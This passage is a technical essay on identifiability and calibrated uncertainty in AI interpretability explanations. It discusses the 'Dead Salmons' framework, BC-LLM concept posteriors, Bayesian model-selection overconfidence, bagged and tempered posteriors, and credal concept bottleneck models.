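*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to describe all these problems. It defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- $\mu$, a distribution over the questions that an explanation should answer, such as "what will the network output for this input?" or "what will it output if we set this component to 1?"
- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of explanations that the analyst is willing to consider.
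- $D$, a measure of the difference between an explanation's answer and the network's actual behaviour.

The error of an explanation $e$ is its average over the questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q)\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. In the digit test, the questions are the four trained sums, the explanations are the possible readings, and the error is 1 for a wrong sum. Three explanations have an error of 0, so the task is not identifiable.

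The paper's appendix gives an even smaller example. A network receives an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Either component alone is therefore enough to produce the right output.

An explanation names the components that matter and treats the others as fixed at 0. The four possible explanations name neither component, only $A$, only $B$, or both. If $X$ is 1 in half of cases, the explanations have the following errors.

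| Question | Network's output | Neither | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | $X$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Set $A$ to 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Set $A$ to 0** | $X$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Set $B$ to 1** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Set $B$ to 0** | $X$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without interventions, three explanations fit perfectly. A preference for simplicity rules out the correct one, which includes both components. It also doesn't distinguish between $A$ and $B$, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

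Interventions show which explanation is correct. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1. The explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that includes only $A$. If all five questions count equally, the average error is 0.7 for the explanation with neither component, 0.2 for each explanation with one component, and 0 for the explanation with both.

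A Bayesian analyst would reach the same conclusion even with a strong preference for simplicity. Three explanations fit without interventions: either component alone, or both together. If each single component is ten times as probable as both together, the prior probabilities are 48%, 48% and 5%. More observations of ordinary inputs and outputs will never change these numbers, but the two interventions raise the probability of the right explanation, both components together, from 5% to 100%.

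### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. In underspecification, the observations don't determine which mechanism the system uses. A driving network might have one detector that responds to both pedestrians and red lights, or a separate detector for each, and its actions alone don't show which. In overdetermination, the system contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, as in the network with $A$ and $B$.

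The paper recommends different remedies for underspecification and overdetermination. For underspecification, the analyst can restrict the set of explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. Leemann and colleagues do something similar when they consider only directions that affect separate pixels. For overdetermination, the analyst should ask more questions, usually through interventions, because restricting the explanations to simple ones would hide one of the two mechanisms.

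A restriction produces a unique answer by assumption, and that answer is wrong if the restriction excludes the truth. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report their restrictions, so that readers don't mistake an assumption for a finding. An intervention, by contrast, provides new evidence about the network. More evidence can also help with underspecification. A few labelled pedestrians would show how the driving network uses the name "red light", which is why BEARS is useful for choosing labels.

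### Why asking fewer questions can't help

An analyst might hope to get a single answer by asking a narrower question. Suppose at least one explanation answers every question exactly, and let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of all explanations that do. An explanation that answers a long list of questions correctly also answers any shorter list taken from it. If $\mu'$ contains all the questions in $\mu$ and some others, then

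$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu)$$

Adding questions can therefore eliminate explanations but never bring any back. In the example, one explanation remains after all five questions. Without the two questions about $B$, the explanation that names only $A$ still fails when the analyst sets $A$ to 0. Without any interventions, three explanations remain.

The additional questions have to be the right ones, though. It is obvious which components to change in the small network, but in a large network a backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it. A common test, the interchange intervention, replaces a component's value with the value it has for a different input, such as setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that incompatible explanations can do equally well on many such tests.

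The rule about adding questions also depends on some explanation being exactly right. Suppose one explanation has errors of 0.1 and 0.3 on two questions, and another has an error of 0.2 on both. If the analyst asks only the first question, the first explanation fits better. If the analyst asks both and weights them equally, each explanation has an average error of 0.2, so the extra question creates a tie.

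## When a posterior is confident and wrong

When no candidate explanation is exactly right, two of them can be equally good in the long run. As data accumulate, the posterior usually gives nearly all the probability to one of the two, chosen by chance, rather than half to each. The analyst may then see a probability of 99%, the same as a well-supported explanation would get.

### What calibration would mean for an explanation

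A posterior over explanations is calibrated if the claims it assigns probabilities to are true as often as those probabilities imply. About 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80%, such as "smoking belongs in the concept set", should be true. Likewise, about 95% of its 95% credible sets should contain the right answer.

A hospital can check its readmission forecasts within a month by counting the patients who came back, but it has no such record of which concepts were right. Researchers know the right concepts only in simulations where they planted them. If every candidate is wrong, it is unclear even what to compare the posterior with. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) points out that a misspecified model has no "true parameter" for an interval to contain. For concept sets, one substitute is to check whether a concept belongs to the set that predicts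 best, but on real data nobody knows that set either.

Feng and colleagues describe BC-LLM's uncertainty as calibrated, but most of their measures test its predictions. One measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Across 37 families of birds, BC-LLM scored 0.428 and the image network scored 0.457. The network has no named concepts but still gets a score, so the score can't measure confidence in concepts. In the readmission study, BC-LLM and the method that adds concepts step by step both scored 0.14, although clinicians rated BC-LLM's concepts as more relevant. Raising the probability of the smoking concept from 50% to 99% changes no forecast on the 92 of 100 invented notes where smoking and alcohol agree.

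Another measure is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. Feng and colleagues computed it for predictions about birds from species the models had not seen in training, so no available answer was right. BC-LLM averaged 0.865 and the one-summary method 0.663, but the network without concepts had the highest entropy, 0.914.

Concept precision and recall come closer, because they compare the posterior with planted concepts. Precision is the average posterior probability that a learned concept is one of the true ones. Recall is the average posterior probability that the learned set contains a given true concept. An overconfident method can score higher on both than a calibrated one. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with one true concept. In each task, a calibrated method gives one candidate a probability of 80% and another 20%, and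 the first is right in 80 tasks and the second in 20. Its precision and recall are both 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gave the first candidate 100% every time, both scores would rise to 0.80, although it would be certain and wrong in 20 tasks.

### A test that would count

A proper test of calibration needs many planted answers:

1. Draw a concept set and its coefficients from the prior, and use them to generate artificial outcomes for real notes.
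2. Run the whole method on these outcomes, including the language model's proposals and labels.
3. Repeat this with many different concept sets.
4. Group the resulting claims by stated probability, and compare each group with the share of its claims that are true.

Rewordings should count as one concept, or the test will penalise a posterior for dividing its probability between them.

Geneticists check a method's stated probabilities by planting causal variants in simulated data. *FINEMAP-miss* did this with data that combined several studies, some of which lacked information on some variants. The standard method, FINEMAP, was severely overconfident unless the researchers first filled in the missing information. When variants were grouped by their stated probability of being causal, most groups had far fewer causal variants than those probabilities implied.

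The experiment with planted concepts can't serve as such a test because it used the same five concepts throughout. Estimating how often claims assigned 80% probability are true, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, requires 64 independent claims. Each run of BC-LLM takes about 20,000 labelling queries, so 100 runs would take about two million, or fewer if the runs shared answers.

A method that passes a calibration test on simulated data may still fail on real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* examined a model that estimates when species of horsefly diverged. The estimates were well calibrated on data simulated from the model, but a separate check showed that the model's assumptions about the shape of the evolutionary tree did not match the real data. A test for concept models should therefore include simulations with realistic faults,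 such as wrong labels and a true concept that the method can't propose.

On real data, analysts can at least check whether confident claims still hold when more data are added. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, propose a "replication failure rate" that compares results from part of a sample with results from the whole. Several widely used genetic methods, including SuSiE, had high failure rates. If a posterior is calibrated, the probability it gives a concept after more data must on average equal the probability it gives now. A concept with 99% probability on half the data should therefore fall below 1% on the full data in at most about 1% of cases.

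Milder failures are harder to interpret. In simulations for *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, about 33% of the variants with a probability above 0.9 reached that level again in an independent sample of the same size, and 71% did in a sample twice as large. A failure to replicate may mean only that the second sample was too small. A claim can also replicate every time just because the samples share the same bias.

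Stated probabilities can be too low as well as too high. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, found that in most of their simulated scenarios, credible sets contained the causal variant more often than stated. This happens because geneticists mostly study regions with large effects, where the variant is easier to find. Pal and Ghosal (2024), in *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection*, studied a method that shrinks small coefficients to zero, and found that its intervals for non-zero coefficients contained the true value less often than stated. They derived an exact correction, but it only applies to variables that are uncorrelated with all the others, which is rare for concepts.

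### Three behaviours of Bayesian model choice

Biologists encountered false confidence early because they use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees. Different analyses of the same species sometimes gave conflicting trees, each with a probability close to 100%. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) compared two equally good models on increasingly large datasets and found three behaviours.

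| Yang and Zhu's name | Posterior in large datasets | When it happens | Example with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Settles at a sensible value | The models are identical or overlap | Two wordings of one question |
| **Bad** | Varies from dataset to dataset | The models differ, but make the same predictions once fitted | Two irrelevant concepts competing for a spare place in the set |
| **Ugly** | Near 0 or 1, at random | The models are equally wrong and make different predictions | Two imperfect stand-ins for a missing concept |

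The sensible value can differ from 50%. Suppose one model restricts a coin's chance of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, while another allows anything from 0 to 1. If the coin is fair, the probability of the first model settles at 5/6, because its range is narrower and still contains the true value.

The experiment with planted concepts shows the second behaviour, since each set had six places for five true concepts. An irrelevant concept in the sixth place has a best coefficient of zero, so any two such concepts eventually give the same predictions. Their relative probabilities still don't settle at 50%. If the two are uncorrelated and equally common, one gets more than 90% of their combined probability in about 5% of large datasets. Yang and Zhu consider this behaviour less serious in theory, because the fitted coefficients show that the choice makes no difference.

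They illustrate the third behaviour with a fair coin and two wrong models, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. After $x$ heads in $n$ tosses, the odds for the first model are

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{2x-n}$$

The posterior depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Both models have a probability between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is within five of $n/2$. The typical gap between heads and tails grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so this becomes rare as $n$ increases.

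| Tosses | Datasets in which neither model exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

The data contain no evidence for either model over the other, but with a million tosses one of them almost always exceeds 99%.

If one model is slightly less wrong than the other, the posterior eventually favours it, but becomes confident before it becomes reliable. Yang and Zhu change the first model's chance from 0.4 to 0.42, which is closer to the truth. With 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. It doesn't happen when both models err in the same direction. With chances of 0.4 and 0.42, for example, the better model dominates.

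Yang and Zhu take seriously the Bayesian reply that the analyst is at fault for leaving the fair coin off the list. Adding it solves the problem, but the analyst has to know what is missing. They also consider extreme sensitivity to the assumed model undesirable in any method.

The same instability occurs in published research. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine versions of a widely used macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They drew 1,000 new datasets by resampling the original one and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of them, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

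### Two stand-ins for a missing concept

Suppose patients return to hospital because they have nobody at home to help with their medication. The candidate list lacks this concept but contains two stand-ins, "lives alone" and "is widowed", which are equally accurate indicators of whether a patient has help. The two disagree on 1,000 notes, and on those notes each matches the outcome half the time.

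As in earlier examples, each explanation gives a 90% chance of readmission if its concept is present and 10% if not. Each note on which the two disagree therefore multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one of them. The posterior depends only on the lead, meaning how many more outcomes match one stand-in than the other. A lead of two gives odds of 81 to 1, just short of 99%, and a lead of four gives 6,561 to 1. With 1,000 notes, the lead is two or less in 8% of datasets, and in the other 92% one stand-in has a posterior probability above 99%. The average lead is about 25, which gives odds of more than $10^{23}$ to 1.

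Earlier, the chance of getting odds of 99 to 1 for the wrong concept was at most 1 in 99. That limit holds only if one of the two explanations is true, and here neither is.

More data can reverse which stand-in the posterior favours. If a stand-in has more than 99% of the posterior probability after the first 500 disagreements, there is about a 19% chance that it will have less than 1% after all 1,000. With a calibrated posterior, that chance would be at most about 1%. The problem remains when there is a small real difference between the stand-ins. If the outcome matched "lives alone" in 52% of the disagreements, "is widowed" would still get more than 99% in about 9% of datasets.

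Unlike the two stand-ins, two wordings of the same question always give the same answers, so the lead stays at zero and the posterior stays at the prior. The data also can't show which stand-in is better, but in that case the posterior doesn't reflect this.

### Fitted coefficients and larger sets

In practice the analyst estimates the chances instead of fixing them at 90% and 10%. Suppose the stand-ins agree on another 4,000 notes, and the outcome matches both 90% of the time. Over all 5,000 notes, the outcome then matches each stand-in about 82% of the time. With this estimate, each disagreement multiplies the odds by about 4.6 instead of 9. A lead of four is still enough for 99%, so the share of datasets with a confident winner stays at 92%.

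The problem still occurs when the relationship is weaker, but it takes more data. If the outcome matched in 60% of the 4,000 shared notes, the estimated chance would be 58%, and a stand-in would need a lead of 16. Just under two thirds of datasets would reach that lead, rising to 88% with ten times as many notes of each kind. Yang and Zhu likewise found that free parameters don't prevent the third behaviour. Whether it occurs depends on whether the models still make different predictions at their best-fitting values.

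Allowing both stand-ins in one set makes a bigger difference. With a 90% match on the shared notes, a logistic regression with an intercept of −2.2 and a coefficient of 2.2 for each stand-in gives a readmission chance of 10% if neither is present, 50% if one is and 90% if both are. These are the right chances, and the posterior will become nearly certain of the pair. The pair is the correct answer to which listed concepts predict readmission, but a reader who concludes that widowhood itself sends people back to hospital will be wrong, because the cause is the missing help.

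Oelrich and colleagues give a more general reason to expect fewer problems when one model can include a competing model's variables. They showed that the log odds between two linear regressions vary more between datasets if the regressions approximate the truth in very different ways, if they have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, or if both underestimate the randomness in the data. Nested sets, such as "lives alone" by itself and with "is widowed", overlap a lot, which should reduce this variation.

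But BC-LLM compares sets of a fixed size, so neither of two different sets can contain the other. If the list had three equally good stand-ins and each set held two concepts, there would be three equally imperfect pairs. One pair would get nearly all the probability, again at random.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, found a case where allowing more variables made the explanation worse. They simulated ten correlated variables and an outcome that depended only on the cube of the fifth, but the candidate models were all linear regressions. When a model could contain only one variable, the posterior correctly concentrated on the fifth. When it could contain two, the best approximations to the curve used either the second and third variables or the seventh and eighth. In large datasets the posterior concentrated on one of these pairs, each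 about equally often, and so excluded the fifth variable.

### Tempered and bagged posteriors

One proposed repair is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(e \mid D) \propto P(D \mid e)^{\eta}\, P(e)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the posterior never moves from the prior.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the ordinary posterior favours increasingly complicated curves as the sample grows, although the simplest model is the best one available. The outcomes have no relationship to the input, so the right curve is a flat line. Half of the points lie exactly on that line and the others scatter around it, but the models assume equal scatter everywhere. This can't happen in the same way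 with yes-or-no outcomes, which have no separate level of scatter, but Grünwald and van Ommen cite a proof of a similar failure in an artificial classification problem.

Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by predicting each observation from the ones before it. It chooses a low value if the posterior stays spread over models that disagree. In one example with 100 points, it chose about 0.4 and the predictions became good again. When the model was right, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary inference.

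For the two stand-ins, a learning rate of $\eta = 0.4$ helps little. The lead needed for a 99% posterior rises from four to six, and 87% of datasets still reach it. Reducing this share to 5% would require an $\eta$ of about 0.03, and smaller still in larger datasets. Tempering also slows learning when one candidate is right. In the earlier example where smoking and alcohol disagree on 2% of notes, setting $\eta = 0.4$ means the hospital would need about 327 notes instead of 131 to reach expected odds of 99 to 1.

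Huggins and Miller study a different repair, the bagged posterior. The analyst draws $M$ observations at random from the $N$ in the dataset, allowing repeats, and computes the posterior as if they were the real data. After repeating this $B$ times, the analyst averages the results:

$$P^*(e \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} P(e \mid D_b)$$

where $D_b$ is the $b$-th resampled dataset. If the lead of one stand-in is small compared with its chance variation, some of the resampled datasets will favour the other, and the average will be moderate.

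Huggins and Miller prove that if two models are equally wrong and $M = N$, each model's bagged posterior probability is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt{N}$, that probability approaches 0.5. They recommend $M = N^{0.95}$ as a default, and $M = N^{0.75}$ when the models are probably far from the truth and there is enough data. For the 1,000 disagreements, $M$ would be 708 by default and 178 in the second case.

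| Method | Datasets in which a stand-in exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary posterior** | 92% |
| **Tempered, $\eta = 0.4$** | 87% |
| **Bagged, $M$ = 1,000** | About 2% |
| **Bagged, $M$ = 178** | Almost none |

Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. When the average evidence for the better model is twice its standard deviation, the ordinary posterior strongly favours the worse model in about 1 in 50 datasets. With $M = N$, the bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% probability in fewer than 7 in 100,000 datasets.

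Comparing the bagged posterior with the ordinary one can reveal a faulty model even when the right answer is unknown. If the model is right and $M = N$, the bagged posterior of a coefficient has about twice the variance of the ordinary one. Huggins and Miller use this ratio to define an index that is near 0 when the ratio is about two and positive when the ordinary posterior is overconfident. The index was 0.03 for a diabetes dataset and 0.62 and 1.00 for two house-price datasets.

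The main drawback of bagging is that the analyst has to compute about 100 posteriors. For BC-LLM, that would mean 100 runs. The runs could share labels for concepts that come up in several of them, but each run would also produce new concepts to label. The bagged posterior is also less confident when one of the candidates is right. If both are wrong, bagging only divides the probability more evenly between them.

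### Short runs and a greedy start

The calculations so far assumed an exact posterior, but a sampler only approximates it. A rival with 10% of the exact posterior probability has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 independent samples. The chance is higher with BC-LLM because its samples are not independent.

A sampler that changes one concept at a time may also be unable to reach a rival set of concepts. Huggins and Miller's two winning pairs have no variable in common, so a sampler would have to pass through a mixed pair to move between them. If a mixed pair had a log-likelihood 10 lower on the half of the data that decides acceptance, the sampler would accept a move to it about once in 22,000 attempts. BC-LLM considers about 200 candidates in a run with four concepts, so it would report 100% for whichever pair it found first.

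The greedy first round adds to this risk because few later rounds follow in which its choices could be replaced. With four concepts, five rounds produce only 20 sets, so keeping the last 20 means keeping them all. The shares in the readmission study are all multiples of one seventeenth, which would fit a sample of 16 sets from the later rounds plus the last set from the greedy round.

Suppose the greedy choice and a rival each have a correct posterior probability of 50%. In each later round, the language model proposes the rival half the time, and a proposed rival replaces the greedy choice half the time. The greedy choice remains through all four rounds with probability $0.75^4$, or 32%, so in about a third of runs the analyst would see 100% for a concept whose correct probability is 50%.

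Several runs from different starting sets would reveal both problems if their results differed. Huggins and Miller analysed whale evolution with two independent runs of four linked samplers each, took a million steps and discarded the first quarter. A million steps would be impractical for BC-LLM, but it could be run from two different starting sets.

### Wrong labels and missing concepts

BC-LLM treats the language model's answers as the true values of each concept. The posterior may therefore give more probability to a stand-in that is easy to label than to the right concept. Suppose smoking is the true concept and the outcome matches it 90% of the time, but the language model mislabels smoking at random on 20% of notes. It labels alcohol perfectly, and alcohol agrees with the patient's actual smoking on 92% of notes. The outcome then matches the smoking labels 74% of the time and the alcohol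 labels 84% of the time.

With these rates, the expected log odds reach the equivalent of 99 to 1 for alcohol after about 36 notes, and further notes strengthen the wrong conclusion. The posterior favours alcohol whenever the error rate for smoking exceeds 8%, the share of notes on which the two concepts truly differ. Neither a longer run nor a bagged posterior would correct this, because every resampled dataset contains the same kind of errors. To find the errors, the analyst has to compare a sample of the labels with the notes.

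A missing concept has a similar effect. BC-LLM has no fixed list of concepts, but if its language model never generates "has nobody at home to help", the sampler can only choose among substitutes for it. The proof that BC-LLM finds the best concepts assumes this does not happen.

The posterior only compares candidates with each other, so it can't show that a concept is missing. To check for that, the analyst can compare each candidate's predictions with what happened. Yang and Zhu mention a standard method of generating artificial data from the fitted model and checking whether they resemble the real data. For the two stand-ins, the clearest evidence is in the 1,000 notes on which they disagree. With the fixed chances, the winning explanation predicts that it will match about 900 of those outcomes, give or take 10, but it matches only about 500. The analyst can then reread those notes to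 find out what else the readmitted patients had in common.

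## Arguments for and against calibrated uncertainty about explanations

A posterior can give 99% to a concept that came out ahead by chance, so a hospital might prefer an explanation with no probability attached. The case for attaching one anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Analysts infer explanations from limited evidence.
2. Several explanations often fit that evidence about equally well.
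3. If a report names only one of them, its readers can't tell that there are others.
4. Some readers will then act on a wrong explanation, and with more confidence than the evidence justifies.
5. Reports should therefore give the probability of each explanation, or at least list the explanations that the evidence leaves open.

Explanations can change what people do. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, points out that American law requires lenders to give a specific reason when they refuse a loan. An applicant told that she made too many credit inquiries will stop applying for a while. If the reason under an equally accurate model would have been her short credit history, she may be changing the wrong thing.

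### The Dead Salmons proposals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the photographs. The paper argues that a claim about how a network works is also a statistical inference and needs the same safeguards. Such a claim should come with a measure of its uncertainty, just as an effect reported in a clinical trial should come with a confidence interval.

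The paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail. In the hospital they would look like this:

- **Estimation error:** a different sample of notes would have pointed to a different concept.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation on the list fits badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatched claim:** a probe finds smoking in the network's activations, and the analyst reports that the network uses it.

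A posterior describes estimation error and non-identifiability, but does not reveal misspecification or a mismatched claim. The paper therefore recommends that, alongside probabilities, researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, which explanations they considered and how they measured fit. They should also report the error of the best explanation, which reveals misspecification. If the evidence could not single out one explanation, they should report all those it cannot distinguish.

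To guard against findings like the salmon's, researchers should repeat the analysis on networks that lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If $B$ copies give scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the trained network scores $T$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty copies can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them does as well as the trained network.

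In one of the paper's experiments, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. They did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors that enter the network, and it is still present after they pass through random layers. A probe can therefore do better than guessing without revealing anything about what the network learned to compute.

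### Probabilities that repeat the prior

If smoking and the "lifestyle" heading appear in exactly the same notes, a posterior that splits their combined probability 70 to 30 only reproduces the analyst's prior split. A reader may mistake that split for a finding. Critics can argue that it would be more candid to report only that one of the two concepts explains the behaviour.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes credal sets as sets of plausible probability distributions. They are a compromise that avoids the single precise prior of a Bayesian model. For explanations, the analyst can run Bayes' rule with every prior in a range and report the lowest and highest results. Suppose colleagues' priors for smoking, against a single rival, range from 10% to 90%. If the rival is alcohol and the data favour smoking by 81 to 1, the posteriors range from 90% to 99.9%, so the disagreement hardly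 matters. If the rival is the heading, the posteriors still range from 10% to 90%, which shows that the data did not favour either explanation.

The range of priors is a choice, however. If it includes priors arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%, the posteriors will also run from almost 0% to almost 100%, whatever the data. Nor does a wide range of posteriors show that two concepts are equivalent, because it can also result from too little data.

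Econometricians have methods for reporting a set of possible values without a prior over its members. Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, distinguish a credible set for an unknown quantity from one for the full range of values the data allow. In the earlier example of ages recorded in completed years, the exact average lies between 70 and 71. With a flat prior and millions of patients, a 95% interval for the exact average runs from about 70.03 to 70.98. If the exact average is 70.99, adding more patients won't make the interval include it.

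The analyst can instead infer the range itself. With 10,000 patients and a standard error of 0.1 years, the analyst can be 95% sure that the range includes everything from 70.2 to 70.8 and nothing outside 69.8 to 71.2. Liao and Simoni prove that in large samples such statements are true at least as often as their stated probability. Their method is for ranges without gaps, so the proof doesn't apply directly to a few separate concepts. But the hospital can follow the same principle by reporting the probability of the group, such as 99.7% for "smoking in any wording", and labelling any split within the group as prior opinion.

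That opinion can still be useful. Doctors know that a heading on a form doesn't cause heart failure, and a hospital deciding where to spend money should use this knowledge, which the set alone would leave out.

### Credal concept bottleneck models

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDENCE, a concept model for text that gives each concept a probability range. CREDENCE runs five concept detectors on top of one language model and uses their lowest and highest probabilities as the ends of the range. A separate module estimates how much human readers would disagree about the concept. For a restaurant review with the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", an ordinary model might give a 60% probability that the service was good. CREDENCE is meant to show whether the uncertainty arises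 because the detectors were trained on too few such phrases or because the sentence is ambiguous to people too.

The intervals carry through to the prediction. If concept $k$ has weight $w_k$ and interval $[\underline{p}_k, \overline{p}_k]$, the lowest possible score is

$$\underline{\ell} = b + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\,\underline{p}_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k\,\overline{p}_k$$

and swapping the two ends of each interval gives the highest. Suppose good service has a weight of 3 and an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, noise has a weight of −2 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and $b$ is −1. The score then lies between 0 and 1.2, which in a model with two outcomes means a probability between 50% and 77%.

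On restaurant reviews, in the version with the smallest language model, the detectors' disagreement correlated with the model's errors at 0.25, compared with at most 0.20 for eight other methods. Its ambiguity estimates correlated with how often readers answered "unknown" at 0.74, compared with at most 0.36 for the others. This second advantage is partly expected, because Mukherjee and colleagues trained that module on readers' disagreement. The version was slightly less accurate than the other methods, at 68% compared with about 70%.

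These intervals measure uncertainty about the value of a concept in one review. The list of concepts and their weights are fixed, so no interval measures uncertainty about whether service matters to the rating at all. The intervals can also miss the right value, because five detectors that use the same language model can all repeat its mistakes.

### Ties that remain

Estimating uncertainty doesn't remove non-identifiability, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself says. A hospital that learns that two explanations each have a 50% probability still doesn't know which is right, but it can look for evidence that would distinguish them, such as notes that mention smoking but have no heading.

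This reply works only if the uncertainty estimate reveals the tie, and some estimates don't. The paper's accepted measures of uncertainty are a posterior, a confidence set or the variation between repeated analyses. Suppose a method picks the best-fitting concept and breaks ties alphabetically. Across 1,000 resampled datasets, it will return "lifestyle heading" rather than "smoking" every time. The explanation would look stable, while an exact posterior would show both concepts. Repeating an analysis measures estimation error but doesn't necessarily reveal equivalent explanations, so researchers need a separate check for them.

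### Explanations that predict equally well

A pragmatist may not care which of two explanations is right if both make the same predictions. This is reasonable when the explanations are two wordings of the same question. But other explanations agree only on the inputs the analyst happened to collect, so it matters which one is right when predicting the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Suppose smoking is the true explanation, with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 as before, and smoking and alcohol differ on 2% of notes. Forecasts based on smoking are right for 90% of patients, and forecasts based on alcohol are right for 88.4%. In a clinic where half the patients smoke or drink but not both, the smoking forecasts are still right for 90%, but the alcohol forecasts are right for only 50%.

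Li proves a general version. Suppose an explanation's average loss on the original data is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's, but in some region it is worse by at least $\delta$. If the new data take an extra share $\lambda$ of their cases from that region, the explanation does worse than the true model by at least

$$\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

Here $\delta$ is 0.8, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.016 and $\lambda$ is 0.49, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.38. The actual gap is 0.40. The theorem requires the region to exist in the original data, so it doesn't cover the heading, which never appeared without smoking. But the heading can cause the same problem, because a network that relies on it will change its predictions when the hospital redesigns its forms. Similarly, the network that takes pedestrians for red lights is safe only until someone changes the driving rule.

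### Simplicity and other virtues

When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest, or the one that agrees best with what they already know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this, and treats such criteria as restrictions on which explanations to consider or as priors over them. On that view, the criteria help determine the posterior and aren't an alternative to it.

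Preferences for fit, brevity or structure also leave some explanations tied. In the paper's small network, the explanation that names only component $A$ and the one that names only $B$ are mirror images, so no such preference can favour one over the other. The paper also cites experiments on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had required both a good fit and the smallest possible size.

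A virtue of an explanation, such as medical plausibility, is evidence for it only if true explanations tend to have that virtue. Medical plausibility is a good reason to expect smoking to predict patients' health at other hospitals better than the heading does. It is a much weaker reason to think that a network uses smoking, because training rewards the network for using anything that predicts the outcome, and a heading is easy to detect. Medical plausibility can therefore justify a strong prior about what predicts health at other hospitals but almost none about what the network uses.

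### Probabilities that nobody can check

An analyst who is overconfident about concepts may never be found out, because the hospital doesn't learn which concepts were right. A weather forecaster who was equally overconfident, with only half of her 80% forecasts coming true, would soon lose her audience. The hospital could also mistake a figure like "smoking: 83%" for a measurement.

This objection is the hardest to answer because tests with planted concepts and checks against later data can expose some bad posteriors, but neither can confirm that a posterior on real data is good.

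Leaving out the probability doesn't solve the problem, though, because readers may treat an explanation without one as certain. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. It measured trust by the gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction, with a smaller gap meaning more trust. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. The estimates are imprecise, and the confidence intervals allow for random explanations widening the gap by as much as 1.5 years. Still, the result gives no reason to think people reliably notice a bad explanation without help.

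A more modest report would state the evidence and the assumptions behind it, for example "the data favour smoking over alcohol by 81 to 1 if the chances are 0.9 and 0.1". Readers could then apply their own priors and question the assumed chances. Reports should call a method "calibrated" only if it has passed a test with many planted answers. For any other method, a stated probability of 95% follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody knows how often such claims are true.

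### Tests with a controlled error rate

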